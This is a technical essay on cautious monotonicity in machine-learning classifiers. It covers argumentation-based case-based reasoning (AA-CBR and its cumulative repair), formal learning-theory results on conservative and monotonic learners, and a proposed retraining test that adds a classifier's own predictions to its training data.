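If we add {a, b, c} to the file with its predicted outcome, +, it attacks {a, b}−. That leaves {a}+ without a successful attacker, so AA-CBR accepts {a}+, which attacks the default. The prediction for {a, b, c, z} changes from − to +.

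| New case | File | Accepted arguments, apart from the new case | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | four cases | {a, b}−, {c}+ | + |
| {a, b, c, z} | four cases | {a, b}−, {c, z}−, default | − |
| {a, b, c, z} | four cases and {a, b, c}+ | {a, b, c}+, {c, z}−, {a}+ | + |

Paulino-Passos and Toni retell this as a story about crimes. Let a be homicide, b self-defence, c defamation, and z proof that the defamatory allegation was true. The file contains a conviction for each crime and an acquittal for each crime with its defence. Carl killed someone in self-defence and defamed someone without proof that his allegation was true. AA-CBR predicts that he is guilty, because nothing excuses the defamation. Dora did the same things but can prove that her allegation was true, so AA-CBR predicts that she is not guilty. If the court convicts Carl first, as predicted, and adds his case to the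 file, AA-CBR instead predicts that Dora is guilty, although she has a defence to both charges.

This happens because the record of Carl's conviction lists all the features of his case with a single outcome and omits that he was guilty only of defamation. AA-CBR therefore treats the conviction as an exception to the rule that self-defence excuses homicide. Default logic lost a conclusion in a similar way, when the reasoner stored "a or b" without recording that it depended on a.

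Paulino-Passos and Toni find it strange that Dora's verdict depends on whether the court has already tried Carl, but they add that whether AA-CBR's behaviour is desirable depends on how the features are related. Suppose the court convicted Carl of homicide because his public insult had provoked the fight, which meant he could no longer claim self-defence. Proof that the insult was true would not help Dora against that charge, so it would be reasonable to expect her conviction. AA-CBR cannot distinguish the two situations because the record {a, b, c}+ is the same in both.

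### Keeping only the cases that surprise the classifier

The repaired version, cAA-CBR (the first c is for "cumulative"), ignores past cases whose outcomes the other cases already predict. Paulino-Passos and Toni define three terms for this, which apply to any classifier and any set of examples S:

- An example is surprising if the classifier does not predict its label when trained on S without it.
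- An example is sufficient if the classifier predicts its label when trained on S with it.
- An example is includable if it is both surprising and sufficient.

A subset S of the file is concise if it consists of exactly those examples in the file that are includable with respect to S. The file with all five cases is not concise, because the other four already predict + for {a, b, c}. The subset without {a, b, c}+ and {a, b}− is not concise either, because its three cases predict + for {a, b}, so {a, b}− should be included. The only concise subset consists of the original four cases.

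cAA-CBR makes its predictions from the concise subset. Suppose that every file has exactly one. Then cautious monotonicity follows:

1. Let S be the concise subset of the file, and add a new example with the label that S predicts for it.
2. The example is not surprising with respect to S, so it is not includable. S therefore still contains exactly the includable examples, which makes it a concise subset of the larger file.
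3. The larger file has only one concise subset, so the classifier still uses S and every prediction stays the same.

This proof would work for any classifier, but many classifiers allow several concise subsets. In the earlier nearest-neighbour example, 0 and 4.9 are labelled − and 10 is labelled +. The subset {0, 10} is concise because it predicts − at 4.9, and {4.9, 10} is concise because it predicts − at 0. These subsets put the boundary in different places, and the definition doesn't specify which to use, so it does not by itself repair this classifier.

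AA-CBR avoids this problem because its prediction for a case depends only on past cases whose features the case contains. Suppose a file without contradictions had two concise subsets, and consider a least specific case that belongs to only one of them. (A case is less specific than another if it has only some of the other's features.) The two subsets contain the same less specific cases, so they make the same prediction for this case when it is left out. It is therefore includable with respect to both subsets or neither, which contradicts its belonging to only one.

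To find the concise subset, an algorithm works through the file from the least specific cases to the most specific:

1. Start with only the default.
2. Take all the unprocessed cases that have no less specific unprocessed case.
3. Use the current model to predict the outcome of each, and keep the cases it gets wrong.
4. Add the kept cases to the model, and repeat from step 2 until no case remains.

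The algorithm doesn't need to check that a case is sufficient. Once it adds a case, that case is its own nearest case, so the model predicts its outcome. Cases the algorithm adds later are not less specific, so they cannot change that prediction.

The algorithm processes the five-case file in three batches:

| Batch | Past case | Current model's prediction | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {a}+ | − | yes |
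| 1 | {c}+ | − | yes |
| 2 | {a, b}− | + | yes |
| 2 | {c, z}− | + | yes |
| 3 | {a, b, c}+ | + | no |

(The printed example initially gives {a, b} and {c, z} the outcome +, but its steps correctly treat both as −.) Since cAA-CBR drops Carl's conviction, it predicts that Dora is not guilty whether the court tries her before or after Carl.

Paulino-Passos and Toni prove that every file without contradictions has exactly one concise subset, that the algorithm finds it, and that cAA-CBR is cautiously monotonic. Their collapse theorem then implies that cAA-CBR also satisfies cut, cumulativity and rational monotonicity. cAA-CBR resembles a conservative learner, which changes its hypothesis only when the data contradict it.

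The operator should not delete the cases that the algorithm drops, because a later case can make them surprising. If {a, c}− joins the five-case file, the nearest other cases to {a, b, c}+ are {a, b}− and {a, c}−, which predict −. The recorded outcome is +, so the case is now surprising and the algorithm keeps it. We want this result if a court decided that case.

However, keeping {a, b, c}+ is a mistake if it was the classifier's own prediction. cAA-CBR now predicts + for both {a, b, c} and {a, b, c, z} because it treats its outdated prediction as an exception. It would predict − for both if the operator had never stored that prediction. Cautious monotonicity guarantees that storing a prediction doesn't change the classifier's predictions at the time, but the stored prediction can still affect them after a later surprise. The operator of a cautiously monotonic classifier therefore still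 has a reason to mark which labels the classifier produced.

### Contradictory records

Real files often contain two cases with the same features and different outcomes. Someone may have made a mistake, or the features may omit a relevant difference, such as one defendant being a minor. The 2020 version of the repair did not cover such files, but the 2021 version does.

Suppose the file contains a conviction and an acquittal for homicide, with no other features. In the original AA-CBR, the two cases attack each other, so neither is accepted. The conviction also attacks the default, and no accepted argument attacks the conviction, so AA-CBR doesn't accept the default either. It therefore predicts "guilty" even though it accepts neither past case.

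cAA-CBR tests both records in the same batch against the same model. The model predicts one of the two outcomes, so exactly one record is surprising, and the algorithm keeps only that one. Here the default predicts "not guilty", so it keeps the conviction. Paulino-Passos and Toni prove that the cases it keeps never contradict each other.

They describe this as tolerance to noise, but the algorithm cannot determine which record is correct. It keeps whichever one disagrees with the less specific cases. If a file contained a hundred acquittals and one mistaken conviction for the same facts, the algorithm would keep the conviction. The number of acquittals makes no difference, because AA-CBR treats the file as a set.

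A contradictory file may have no concise subset. Paulino-Passos and Toni's example is the file {a}+, {a, b}− and {a, b}+. Any concise subset must contain {a}+, because the default predicts − for {a}. None of the four subsets that contain it is concise:

- {a}+ alone predicts + for {a, b}, so {a, b}− is includable but missing.
- {a}+ and {a, b}− predict − for {a, b}. Adding {a, b}+ would create a contradiction, which AA-CBR resolves as +, so {a, b}+ is includable but missing.
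- {a}+ and {a, b}+ include a redundant case, because {a}+ already predicts + for {a, b}.
- All three together predict + for {a, b}, so {a, b}− is not sufficient and does not belong.

The algorithm still returns {a}+ and {a, b}−. The proof of cautious monotonicity above assumes a concise subset, so it does not cover this file, but we can argue directly from the algorithm. Suppose we add a case with the outcome that cAA-CBR predicts for it. If the algorithm had kept a case with exactly these features, that case has the predicted outcome, so the added case is already on file. Otherwise, the added case agrees with the less specific cases that the algorithm kept, so the algorithm drops it.

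### Thirty-two trade secrets cases

Paulino-Passos and Toni tried both versions on 32 US trade secret cases, which researchers in AI and law often use as a test. In a typical case, one company (the plaintiff) sues another (the defendant) for misusing its confidential information. The dataset describes each case by factors that favour one side. For instance, it favours the plaintiff if the defendant knew the information was confidential, and it favours the defendant if the plaintiff had disclosed it in a public forum.

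AA-CBR ignores which side a factor favours, as *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) also points out. In law, if a plaintiff won despite taking no security measures, a plaintiff with good security should win an otherwise identical case. Paulino-Passos and Toni therefore replaced each case that the plaintiff won with one case for every subset of its pro-defendant factors, each combined with all the pro-plaintiff factors. They did the reverse for cases that the defendant won. A plaintiff's win with three pro-defendant factors thus becomes eight cases, and each further pro-defendant factor doubles the number. They acknowledge that this would not scale to large files.

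Some past cases in AA-CBR have no chain of attacks that leads to the default. Paulino-Passos and Toni call them spikes and prove that removing them never changes a prediction. After they removed the spikes from the original version, it had the same arguments and attacks as cAA-CBR, so the two versions make the same predictions for every possible new case.

The two versions of the classifier differ in what happens after a case is added. Paulino-Passos and Toni consider two new claims in which the defendant sold an identical product and knew that the information was confidential. In both, the plaintiff had disclosed the information in negotiations, taken no security measures, and signed an agreement waiving confidentiality. In the weaker claim, the plaintiff had also disclosed the information to outsiders. Both versions predict that the plaintiff wins the stronger claim and loses the weaker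 one.

If a court decides the stronger claim as predicted, adding that decision to the past cases makes the original AA-CBR predict that the plaintiff also wins the weaker claim. A lawyer with both claims could win the weaker one by bringing it second, without any new argument. The order makes no difference with cAA-CBR, because the algorithm drops the stronger claim as unsurprising.

The study shows that the failure can go unnoticed in a real file, since the two versions' predictions on these 32 cases are the same. To detect it, the operator has to add a prediction and check the others again. The study does not show how often the problem would arise in practice, because Paulino-Passos and Toni constructed the two claims to illustrate it and did not estimate how many possible pairs of claims behave this way.

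### Whether following a precedent changes the law

Legal scholarship suggests an objection to the repair. In 2012, John Horty and Trevor Bench-Capon found that "simply following a precedent rule can lead to a change in the law". If they are right, perhaps a model of case law should change when a court decides a case as expected.

Their result concerns a model in which a court must follow an earlier decision unless it can distinguish the new case by pointing to a relevant difference. Suppose a plaintiff once won because the defendant knew that the information was confidential. In a new case, the defendant also knew this, but the plaintiff took no security measures. The court could distinguish the case on that ground and decide for the defendant, but it follows the earlier decision. Courts can then no longer use a lack of security measures to avoid that decision, so the law has become stricter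 even though the court only followed a precedent.

Paulino-Passos and Toni reply that this change does not violate cautious monotonicity. A court that was free to decide either way may now have to decide for the plaintiff, but a court that already had to decide for one side never has to decide for the other. They add that the change occurs only if the court was free to distinguish the case it decided. The earlier cases then did not settle the outcome, so it was not one of their conclusions and cautious monotonicity does not apply.

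The reply defends Horty and Bench-Capon's model, but it shows why a lawyer might not want cautious monotonicity in AA-CBR. AA-CBR predicts an outcome for every case, including those in which a court is free to choose. The past cases nearest to Carl's are an acquittal for homicide in self-defence and a conviction for defamation, so they support different outcomes. If the court was free to choose, its decision is new law, but cAA-CBR ignores the decision because AA-CBR already predicted it. Ignoring a predicted decision is easier to justify when the past cases leave only one permissible outcome.

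### Later versions of AA-CBR

Paulino-Passos and Toni left the accuracy comparison and a full analysis of cAA-CBR's running time to later work. They conjectured that cAA-CBR might save time and memory because it stores fewer cases. Researchers have since extended AA-CBR in several ways, but mostly to improve its accuracy or make better use of the data.

In *Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning (with Appendix)*, Gould, Paulino-Passos and colleagues (2024) let users rank several ways of comparing cases. A doctor can specify that some features of a patient matter more than others. With only one way of comparing cases, their method is identical to the original AA-CBR. Carl's conviction therefore still changes Dora's verdict, and the method is not cautiously monotonic in general. Gould and colleagues mention a cumulative variant as future work. They also report that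 the worst-case time for constructing the attacks in AA-CBR grows with the cube of the number of cases, so ten times as many cases can take a thousand times as long.

In *Supported Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning*, Gould, de Olim Gaul and Toni (2025) remove spikes by letting past cases with the same outcome support each other. If one case supports a second and the second attacks a third, the first also counts as attacking the third. This does not prevent the failure. In the file with four cases, no case supports another, so the predictions are the same as before. The added case {a, b, c}+ supports {c}+, which attacks the default, so {a, b, c}+ attacks the default too. Nothing attacks {a, b, c}+, so the prediction for {a, b, c, z} again changes from − to +.

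The supported version has no accuracy results of its own, but de Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues (2025) include it as an option in an image classifier in *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation*. A neural network identifies the objects in an image, and a series of AA-CBR models then classifies the image. They tested the classifier on artificial scenes whose training images contain misleading regularities, such as large cubes that are always grey in one class. It classified 75.1% of test images correctly on a task with three classes and 62.9% on a harder task. An ordinary image network scored 48.7% and 29.4%, while the best competing system, which combines neural and symbolic methods, scored 82.4% and 91.3%.

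Because computation grows with the cube of the number of past cases, de Olim Gaul and colleagues group similar images and use only the centre of each group as a past case. This does not serve the same purpose as cAA-CBR's selection, because a self-labelled image can shift the centre of its group even if the classifier would have predicted its label anyway.

Gould and Toni (2025), in *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning*, replace all-or-nothing attacks with attacks and supports of varying strength, which the model learns by gradient descent. This lets the model handle more than two classes and numerical features. Gould and Toni do not examine cautious monotonicity, and nothing in the method guarantees it. The model learns from definite labels with the cross-entropy loss, and logistic regression trained this way can change its predictions when we add its own predictions to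 the training data.

The table compares these versions with earlier forms of AA-CBR on the same test data.

| Version | Task | Accuracy | Accuracy of earlier AA-CBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-based | brain tumour progression | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Preference-based, with the stage of the disease | brain tumour progression | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Gradual | poisonous or edible mushrooms | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Gradual | brain tumour grade | 0.86 | 0.67 |

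The evidence for preferences is weak because the test set contained only 50 data points, so a difference of 0.06 is only three more correct predictions. The gradual version's advantage is much larger, and a simple neural network scored about the same as the gradual version (0.99 on mushrooms and 0.85 on tumour grade). However, Gould and Toni report their best results, and training often fails. On the tumour-grade data, the model learned from only 11% of the random starting points they tried.

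The original AA-CBR probably scored 0.48 on mushrooms because of how the data are encoded. The data describe every mushroom by the same attributes, and each possible value of an attribute is a separate feature, so every mushroom has the same number of features and none can have all of another's features and more. Each past case is then irrelevant to any new mushroom that is not identical to it, so AA-CBR almost always predicts the default. Gould and Toni's precision and recall figures for AA-CBR are also what we would expect from a classifier that always predicts one class.

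On data like these, the original AA-CBR is already cautiously monotonic, because a past case affects only mushrooms identical to it. The repair would change nothing, so the accuracy would still be 0.48. These four studies do not show whether the repair affects accuracy on data where past cases influence each other, since all of them leave cAA-CBR, or a cumulative variant of their own method, to future work.

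## What the guarantee costs in learning power

cAA-CBR ignores every decision that it already predicted, and a learner that ignores evidence might be unable to learn things that other learners can. In the 1990s, computer scientists studied this question for programs that must identify an unknown set exactly. They found that the answer depends on whether the learner also sees examples from outside the set.

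### Learning in the limit

E. Mark Gold introduced the setting in 1967. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, write that he was partly interested in how children learn to speak. Gold's learner receives an endless sequence of examples from an unknown target set. After each example, it outputs a guess that describes a whole set. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, it repeats one correct description forever. It may change its guess any finite number of times, and it need not detect when it has made its final change.

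Any single set is trivial to learn in this sense, because a program can output the same description every time, so the question is whether one program can learn every set in a given family. Unless stated otherwise, each family below comes with a numbered list of descriptions of its sets, and a program can decide whether a given item belongs to a given set on the list.

Gold considered two kinds of data. With positive examples only, the learner sees members of the target, in any order and with any repetitions, and every member eventually appears. With positive and negative examples, every possible item eventually appears, marked as inside or outside the target. The second kind resembles the training data of a binary classifier, and each of the learner's guesses is then a classifier.

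For example, suppose the family contains the set {1, …, n} for every n, and the learner sees the positive examples 3, 2 and 7. A learner that always chooses the smallest set that fits guesses {1, 2, 3} after the first two examples and {1, …, 7} after the third. It always succeeds, because the largest number in the target eventually appears.

If we add the set of all positive integers to this family, no learner can learn it from positive examples. Suppose one could. We show it the number 1 repeatedly until it guesses {1}, then 2 repeatedly until it guesses {1, 2}, and so on. The learner has to make each of these guesses, because the current number might repeat forever. The whole sequence contains every positive integer, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it never settles on that set. This failure affects all learners, so it isn't caused by restrictions on how a learner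 may change its guess.

### Restrictions on changing a guess

Klaus Jantke, inspired by research on non-monotonic reasoning, and Rolf Wiehagen proposed three such restrictions around 1991. Zeugmann and Lange, in *A Guided Tour Across the Boundaries of Learning Recursive Languages*, give the definitions. If G is one guess and H is the next:

- A strong-monotonic learner never drops an item, so H contains all of G.
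- A monotonic learner never drops an item that belongs to the target, so H contains every member of the target that G contains.
- A weak-monotonic learner never drops an item while its guess fits the data. If all the examples seen by the time it guesses H fit G, then H contains all of G.

Dana Angluin had defined a similar restriction in 1980. Her conservative learner changes its guess only if an example contradicts that guess. The table shows what each restriction permits when the current guess is {1, 2, 3}.

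| Restriction | The example 2 arrives | The example 7 arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Strong-monotonic | may add numbers, may not drop any | may add numbers, may not drop any |
| Monotonic | may drop only numbers outside the target | may drop only numbers outside the target |
| Weak-monotonic | may add numbers, may not drop any | may change in any way |
| Conservative | must keep the guess | may change in any way |

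Lange, Zeugmann and Kapur (1996), in *Monotonic and Dual Monotonic Language Learning*, call weak monotonicity "the analogue in learning theory of cumulativity". A learner that guesses {1, 2, 3} can be read as concluding that 1, 2 and 3 are each in the set. If it then receives 2 as an example, which it had already concluded, weak monotonicity requires it to keep its other conclusions, 1 and 3, as cautious monotonicity does. Weak monotonicity still lets the learner add 4 and 5, which cut forbids. A conservative learner satisfies both cautious monotonicity and cut here.

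Strong monotonicity rules out learning some families that a monotonic learner can learn. *Mapping Monotonic Restrictions in Inductive Inference* (Doskoč and Kötzing, 2020) gives a family that contains the set of all even numbers and, for every k, the set {0, 2, 4, …, 2k, 2k + 1}. A monotonic learner can guess "all even numbers" until an odd number appears, which reveals k. It can then drop the even numbers above 2k because they aren't in the target. A strong-monotonic learner must also guess "all even numbers" at some point if it sees only even numbers. If a large odd number 2k + 1 then appears, it cannot drop the even numbers above 2k, so it fails to learn the target.

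Ordinary monotonicity can also rule out conservative learners. Suppose the family consists of {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. A learner guesses {1, 2} after seeing 1, switches to {1, 3} when 3 arrives, and switches to {1, 2, 3} when 2 arrives. It is conservative because it changes its guess only when an example contradicts it, but it is not monotonic because it correctly included 2, dropped it, and had to add it again.

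### Why weak-monotonic and conservative learners are equally powerful

The learner that adds 4 and 5 after seeing 2 is weak-monotonic but not conservative. Even so, Zeugmann and Lange report that weak-monotonic and conservative learners can learn exactly the same families. Every conservative learner is weak-monotonic, since a guess that stays the same drops nothing. For positive examples, there is also a short proof that a conservative learner can learn any family that a weak-monotonic learner can.

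1. On examples of a target in the family, M never guesses a set G that strictly contains the target. If it did, every later example would fit G, so every later guess would have to contain G, and M could never reach the target.
2. We build a second learner that copies M's guess and holds it until an example contradicts it. It then copies M's current guess.
3. M eventually settles on a correct guess, which no example can contradict. If the second learner copies M after that, it never changes again, so it changes its guess only finitely often.
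4. The guess it finally holds fits every example, so it contains the whole target. By step 1 it is not strictly larger, so it is correct.

The first step applies to the learner that adds 4 and 5. If the target is {1, 2, 3}, no positive example will contradict {1, …, 5}, so weak monotonicity prevents the learner from removing 4 and 5.

### Positive and negative examples

Zeugmann, Lange and Kapur (1992), in *Characterizations of Class Preserving Monotonic and Dual Monotonic Language Learning*, compare the restrictions for learning from positive examples alone and from positive and negative examples. In both cases, strong-monotonic learners can learn fewer families than monotonic ones, and monotonic learners fewer than weak-monotonic ones. With positive and negative examples, weak-monotonic learners can learn every family that any learner can.

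The cautiously monotonic learner that always uses the first rule that fits achieves this if its list contains sets instead of rules. Every wrong set on the list differs from the target on some item, which eventually arrives with its correct mark and eliminates that set. If the target is tenth on the list, the learner changes its guess at most nine times, and only when an item contradicts its current guess.

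This learner can learn everything the others can, and Gold proved that no other learner is uniformly faster at reaching a correct guess that it then keeps. Revising only after a contradiction therefore has no disadvantage in this setting, even if we also require the learner to keep its conclusions about which items are outside the set.

### Positive examples only

With positive examples only, choosing the first set that fits is no longer reliable. Suppose the family contains the set of all positive integers and the sets {1}, {2}, {3} and so on. Wherever the set of all positive integers appears on the list, infinitely many of the single-number sets come after it. The learner never reaches them because the set of all positive integers always fits. A different conservative learner can handle this family by guessing a single-number set until it sees a second number.

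The general difficulty is overgeneralisation, guessing a set that strictly contains the target. Positive examples can never expose this error, so a conservative learner has to avoid it. Angluin's solution was for the learner to guess a set G only after seeing a telltale for it, which is a finite subset of G that is not contained in any smaller subset of G in the family. For {1, …, n}, the number n alone is a telltale, because every set of this form that contains n contains all of {1, …, n}. The set of all positive integers has no telltale in the earlier unlearnable family, because any finite collection of numbers with largest member m is contained in {1, …, m}.

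Angluin studied a family of languages described by patterns, and telltales also explain how to learn these from text. The pattern "axb" describes all strings that start with a, end with b and have at least one letter in between. With only the letters a and b, its shortest strings are "aab" and "abb", and these form a telltale. After seeing "aab", the learner guesses just that string. After also seeing "abb", it guesses "axb". It does not guess the pattern "x", which describes every string, until it has seen "a" and "b". Zeugmann and Lange report that a conservative learner can learn all patterns this way, but that no monotonic learner can if its guesses must be patterns.

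Angluin proved that a family is learnable from positive examples exactly when some program can list the members of a telltale for each set. The program need not indicate when it has finished. Zeugmann and colleagues proved that a conservative learner needs a program that, for some suitable list of descriptions, outputs each telltale in full and then stops. Otherwise, the learner cannot tell whether it has seen enough to guess safely.

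Some families have telltales that a program can list but not complete in this sense. Zeugmann and Lange construct one from the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this for every program. Restated with pairs of numbers, the family contains the following sets for each computer program k:

- the infinite set of all pairs (k, 1), (k, 2), (k, 3) and so on;
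- if program k, given its own number as input, stops after s steps, also the finite set {(k, 1), …, (k, n)} for every n from 1 to s.

An unrestricted learner can learn this family. The first example reveals k, and the learner runs program k for as many steps as it has seen examples. While the program is still running, the learner guesses the infinite set. If the program stops after s steps, the learner checks whether it has seen a pair (k, m) with m larger than s. If it has, the target must be infinite, so it guesses the infinite set. Otherwise, it guesses the finite set that ends with the largest pair seen so far.

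No conservative learner can do this. Suppose one could. We could then use it to find out whether any program k stops:

1. Show the learner (k, 1), (k, 2) and so on, until, after (k, n), its guess contains all the pairs up to (k, n + 1). This has to happen, because the infinite set is in the family.
2. If program k stops after n steps or more, the set {(k, 1), …, (k, n)} is also in the family. The learner's guess strictly contains this set. If the examples then simply repeat these n pairs, nothing contradicts the guess, so the learner keeps it and fails.
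3. Since the learner does not fail, program k either stops in fewer than n steps or never stops. Running it for n steps settles which.

The unrestricted learner succeeds because it can withdraw its guess of the infinite set when its calculation finishes, even though every example has fitted that guess. The conservative learner's loss of power therefore comes from limits on computation. A conservative learner that knew which programs stop could learn this family by waiting for the right telltale. The same holds for every family that is learnable from positive examples, because all of its sets have telltales.

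Restrictions that leave learning possible can still make it slower. Lange and Zeugmann (1995), in *Trading Monotonicity Demands Versus Efficiency*, count how often a learner changes its guess. For every n of at least 1, they construct a family that an unrestricted learner can learn with at most n changes, while strong-monotonic learners need n + 1. They also prove that relaxing a monotonicity requirement can save arbitrarily many changes, depending on the restriction and on which descriptions the learner may use.

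### More general sets and functions

Kötzing and Palenta (2014), in *A Map of Update Constraints in Inductive Inference*, drop the earlier assumption that a program can decide whether an item belongs to a set. They study sets whose members a program can list, even if it cannot always recognise non-members. From positive examples, conservative and weak-monotonic learners are again equally powerful, and again weaker than unrestricted ones. Kötzing and Palenta trace this loss to finite sets. Forbidding a learner to move from a guess to a smaller infinite set inside it does not reduce its power, but forbidding it to move to a smaller finite set reduces its power as much as requiring it to be conservative. The unrestricted learner for the halting family makes such a move to a finite set.

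Some learners receive the data as a set, without order or repetitions, as in Paulino-Passos and Toni's construction. Requiring these learners to be conservative does not further reduce what they can learn. In the halting family, repeated examples give an unrestricted learner more time to run program k. A learner that sees only a set gets no repetitions, so it already lacks the advantage that being conservative would take away.

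With positive and negative examples, the favourable result also holds in several more general settings. *Learning from Informants* (Aschenbach, Kötzing and Seidel, 2018) compares the restrictions for sets that a program can only list. Mohrin (2022), in *Behaviorally Correct Learning from Informants*, reports that strong and ordinary monotonicity reduce learning power in that comparison, while conservative learning does not. Mohrin then allows the learner to keep switching between descriptions of the target, as long as all of them are eventually correct. Weak monotonicity still does not reduce learning power in this setting, but strong and ordinary monotonicity do.

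Doskoč and Kötzing allow the same switching but give only positive examples. They find that monotonic learners can learn more families if they know the order of the examples, but knowing the order does not help strong-monotonic learners. The order of the data can therefore help a learner that is restricted in withdrawing guesses, even though the target does not depend on that order.

The result is different when the target is a function that a program computes, and the learner sees its values one by one. The learner's guesses are programs, which may run forever on some inputs. The data give the correct value for such an input, but the learner cannot always find out that its program will never produce one. Freivalds, Kinber and Wiehagen (1995), in *How Inductive Inference Strategies Discover Their Errors*, prove that learners which revise only after a provable misclassification cannot learn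 everything that unrestricted learners can. The favourable result for sets therefore needs more than complete data, and in the simplest setting it relies on the learner being able to check whether a guess fits.

### What carries over to statistical classifiers

A classifier's training data normally contains examples of every label, and a program can check whether a rule fits an example. Both conditions favour the guarantee. The loss in the halting family also requires infinitely many sets, but a computer with fixed memory can store only finitely many different classifiers. Every set in a finite family has a telltale, and a programmer could in principle store all the telltales in a table.

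Noisy labels are a larger difference. Suppose the lender uses the first cut-off that fits the data from a list running from 30% to 70%, and a borrower at 10% loses their job and defaults. Every cut-off on the list predicts repayment at 10%, so none fits any more. Even if the lender keeps using one of them, the data now contradict it, so a conservative learner may change it at any time, whatever the next example is. Cautious monotonicity for classifiers has no such exception, so we cannot use Gold's setting to work out how much learning power it takes away on noisy data.

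Empirical risk minimisation with a fixed order for ties copes with noise and is cautiously monotonic. A standard calculation shows that it also learns well from a finite sample. Suppose the lender has 100 candidate rules and 2,000 borrowers drawn at random from the population it will serve. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a given rule's error rate on this sample differs from its true error rate by more than 5 percentage points is at most 2e^(−10). The probability that this happens for at least one of the 100 rules is therefore below 1%. So with probability above 99%, the chosen rule's true error rate is at most 10 points higher than that of the best rule on the list. With 20,000 borrowers, the same calculation gives about 3 points. The bound holds however the learner breaks ties, so it covers a fixed order.

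This result does not come from Gold's theorems, which require exact identification but put no limit on the number of examples. The calculation allows some error and limits the number of examples. Lange and colleagues note that researchers have hardly ever compared Gold's setting directly with "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of learning under conditions like the calculation's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* describes more recent work extending Gold's approach to random samples.

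A cautiously monotonic learner can be less accurate on a small file. In the earlier example with three weighted rules, if the weights were accurate, the learner that used only the highest-weighted rule had a 40% chance of being right about Ann, while the vote had a 60% chance. This gap disappears once one rule has more than half the weight, because the vote then always agrees with that rule. More data from a stable population will often give one rule that much weight, but a lender with a new product may have to wait a long time for that.

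The problem in the halting family also arises in practice with longer computation. Suppose a developer adds examples that a neural network already predicts correctly, trains it for longer, and finds weights that fit all the data better. The new weights may change other predictions. Strict cautious monotonicity would require the developer to keep the old predictions until the network mispredicted a new example.

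A lender that rejects everyone its classifier expects to default never observes whether any of them would have repaid. No outcome then contradicts a mistaken prediction of default, just as positive examples alone never contradict a guess that is too large. A learner that revises only when contradicted will keep the mistake unless the lender approves some of these applicants.

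## Measuring lost conclusions when a model is retrained

An operator can test for lost conclusions even when we cannot analyse the learning algorithm by proof, as with stochastic gradient descent on a large neural network. The operator adds some of the classifier's own predictions to its training data, retrains it, and counts the predictions that change.

### The self-label insertion test

The operator needs the training set D, a pool of new inputs, and a separate comparison set of inputs. Neither the pool nor the comparison set needs labels, because the test measures only whether predictions change.

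1. Train on D. Record this reference model's predictions for the pool and the comparison set.
2. Add some of the pool to D, giving each input the label that the reference model predicted.
3. Retrain from scratch with the same settings.
4. Count the inputs in the comparison set whose predicted label changed.

If training is deterministic, a single changed prediction proves that the classifier is not cautiously monotonic. This holds even if the operator added 500 self-labels at once, since cautious monotonicity applies to whole batches.

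A test that finds no changes proves much less. If the predicted label stays the same for all 10,000 comparison inputs, the operator can be 95% confident that this addition changes the label of fewer than 0.03% of such inputs, but a different addition might change more. The added inputs should therefore include some near the class boundary, where self-labels moved the boundaries of nearest-neighbour and maximum-margin classifiers, and some duplicates of examples already in D.

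If training is random, some predictions change for that reason alone. As a control, the operator therefore also needs to retrain on the unchanged D with a new random seed and count the changes in the same way. Reusing the reference model's seed in step 3 does not replace this control, because the added examples can still reorder the training data.

To keep training equally long, the operator should fix the number of training steps, not the number of passes through the data. The size of D can still matter. *LCDB 1.1* traces some peaks in the error of neural networks to how batch size and training set size interact.

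### How many runs the test needs

In an example with invented numbers, the comparison set has 10,000 inputs. Retraining on the same data with a new seed changes 300 predictions (3.0%), and retraining after adding 500 self-labels changes 420 (4.2%). The difference is 120 inputs, or 1.2 percentage points.

If we treat the comparison inputs as independent random draws, the standard error of this excess is about 0.26 points, which gives a 95% interval from 0.7 to 1.7 points. This interval is too narrow because it accounts for variation from the choice of 10,000 inputs but not from the seeds used to retrain the two models. A larger comparison set would reduce only the variation from the choice of inputs.

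Suppose the operator trains five models of each kind and compares each with the reference model:

| Run | New seed, same data | New seed, 500 self-labels added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Average | 3.0% | 4.2% |

The average excess is still 1.2 points, but the spread between runs gives a standard error of 0.4 and a 95% interval from 0.3 to 2.1. An operator who had done only the third run of each kind would have concluded that self-labels make predictions more stable.

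All ten models share one reference model, so any peculiarity of that model affects both columns, and the test is worth repeating with several reference models. The self-labels also carry the reference model's peculiarities into the new training set, which can make the retrained model more like the reference model. The excess can therefore be close to zero, or even negative, although the self-labels affect predictions.

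Comparing the models on each input separately is more sensitive. Suppose the operator trains 20 models on D and 20 with the self-labels, and 19 of the models trained on D predict "repay" for a certain loan applicant but only 4 of the others do. Noise alone would hardly ever produce such a difference, so the self-labels have reversed this prediction.

### Repeating the test with true labels

Some changes after retraining are justified by the new data. To count these separately, the operator repeats the test with labels that people have assigned or observed. Suppose people label 5,000 inputs from the pool, and the reference model was right about 4,500 of them. The operator adds 500 of the labels that agree with the model in one set of runs and the 500 that contradict it in another, so that all the additions are the same size. If the comparison set is also labeled, the operator can count how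 many changes corrected a mistake and how many introduced one. The table gives invented averages for a two-class classifier.

| Added to D | Predictions changed | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (new seeds only) | 3.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 500 self-labels | 4.2% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| 500 true labels that agree | 4.0% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| 500 true labels that contradict | 7.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% |

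Cautious monotonicity forbids the excess changes in the second and third rows and allows those in the last. As with the lender's 35% borrower, the excess in the third row is easier to defend than the excess in the second, because somebody observed the outcomes.

The learning algorithm treats observed labels and self-labels the same way, so these two rows differ only in which inputs the operator added. About 50 of the 500 self-labels are wrong, while all the agreeing labels are right.

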